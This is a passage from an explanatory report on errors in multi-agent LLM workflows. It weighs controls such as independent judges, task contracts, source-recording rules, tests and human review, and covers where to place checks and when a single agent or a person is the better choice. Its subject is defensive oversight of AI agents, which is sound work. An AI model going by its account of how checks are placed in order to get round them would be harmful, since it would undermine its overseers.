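Deviations were flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The orchestrator typically changed its next action but kept the false assumption behind it.

For each run, the annotator also judged which controls would have addressed the error and which was the most direct. The table shows the main controls.

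| Control | Runs in which it would have reached the error | Runs in which it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the worker ignored | 74% | 11 |
| A task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
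| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests | 21% | 8 |

These figures come from a language model's judgments about logs. Nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place, so the 74% does not mean a judge would have prevented 74% of the failures. The figure for tests may also be low because the sample consists mostly of questions rather than software projects.

### Where to put a small number of checks

*Sherlock* (2025) proposes an order for placing checks in a workflow, based on where errors did the most damage in its benchmarks. It always places a check on the final step first, then on the initial steps, and then on the intermediate steps that combine the most inputs. Giving priority to the initial steps fits the results of Wang and colleagues, since an early check can catch an error before other agents build on it.

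For the checkout, the most valuable check would be to test the merged program against the owner's request. The next would be to compare the three assignments with that request, which takes only a few lines of reading and could reveal the missing language requirement. A third could be to test the point where the program applies the discount to the total. Separate reviewers for all three workers would be the least valuable, especially if the workers already run their own tests.

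A simple rule can replace some of the judging. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system shouldn't store any claim without a source, which would have kept out most of the invented facts in their sample. A program can enforce this rule, but someone still has to check that the source supports the claim.

### When one agent or a person is the better choice

A single agent is the better default when the whole job fits comfortably in its context and the parts depend heavily on one another. This avoids the handoffs in which requirements get lost, and the tokens saved can be used for a final executable check. The multi-agent system VeriMAP generally cost more than a single GPT-4.1 agent but barely beat it on competition mathematics. Dividing the work makes more sense when the material is too large for one agent or the parts are largely independent.

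Human review is worthwhile when a false acceptance would do serious harm, such as charging thousands of customers the wrong amount, or when only the user can say what the request meant. The table's low ranking of human review is weak evidence about such cases, because none of those 95 runs had a harmful effect on an outside system.

An inexpensive check can reduce how much a person has to review. With the stricter check in the example, a reviewer would read 42 accepted results instead of all 100 and look for 6 bad ones instead of 60. The reviewer would miss the four good results that the check rejected, so the orchestrator should also send a sample of the rejected results.
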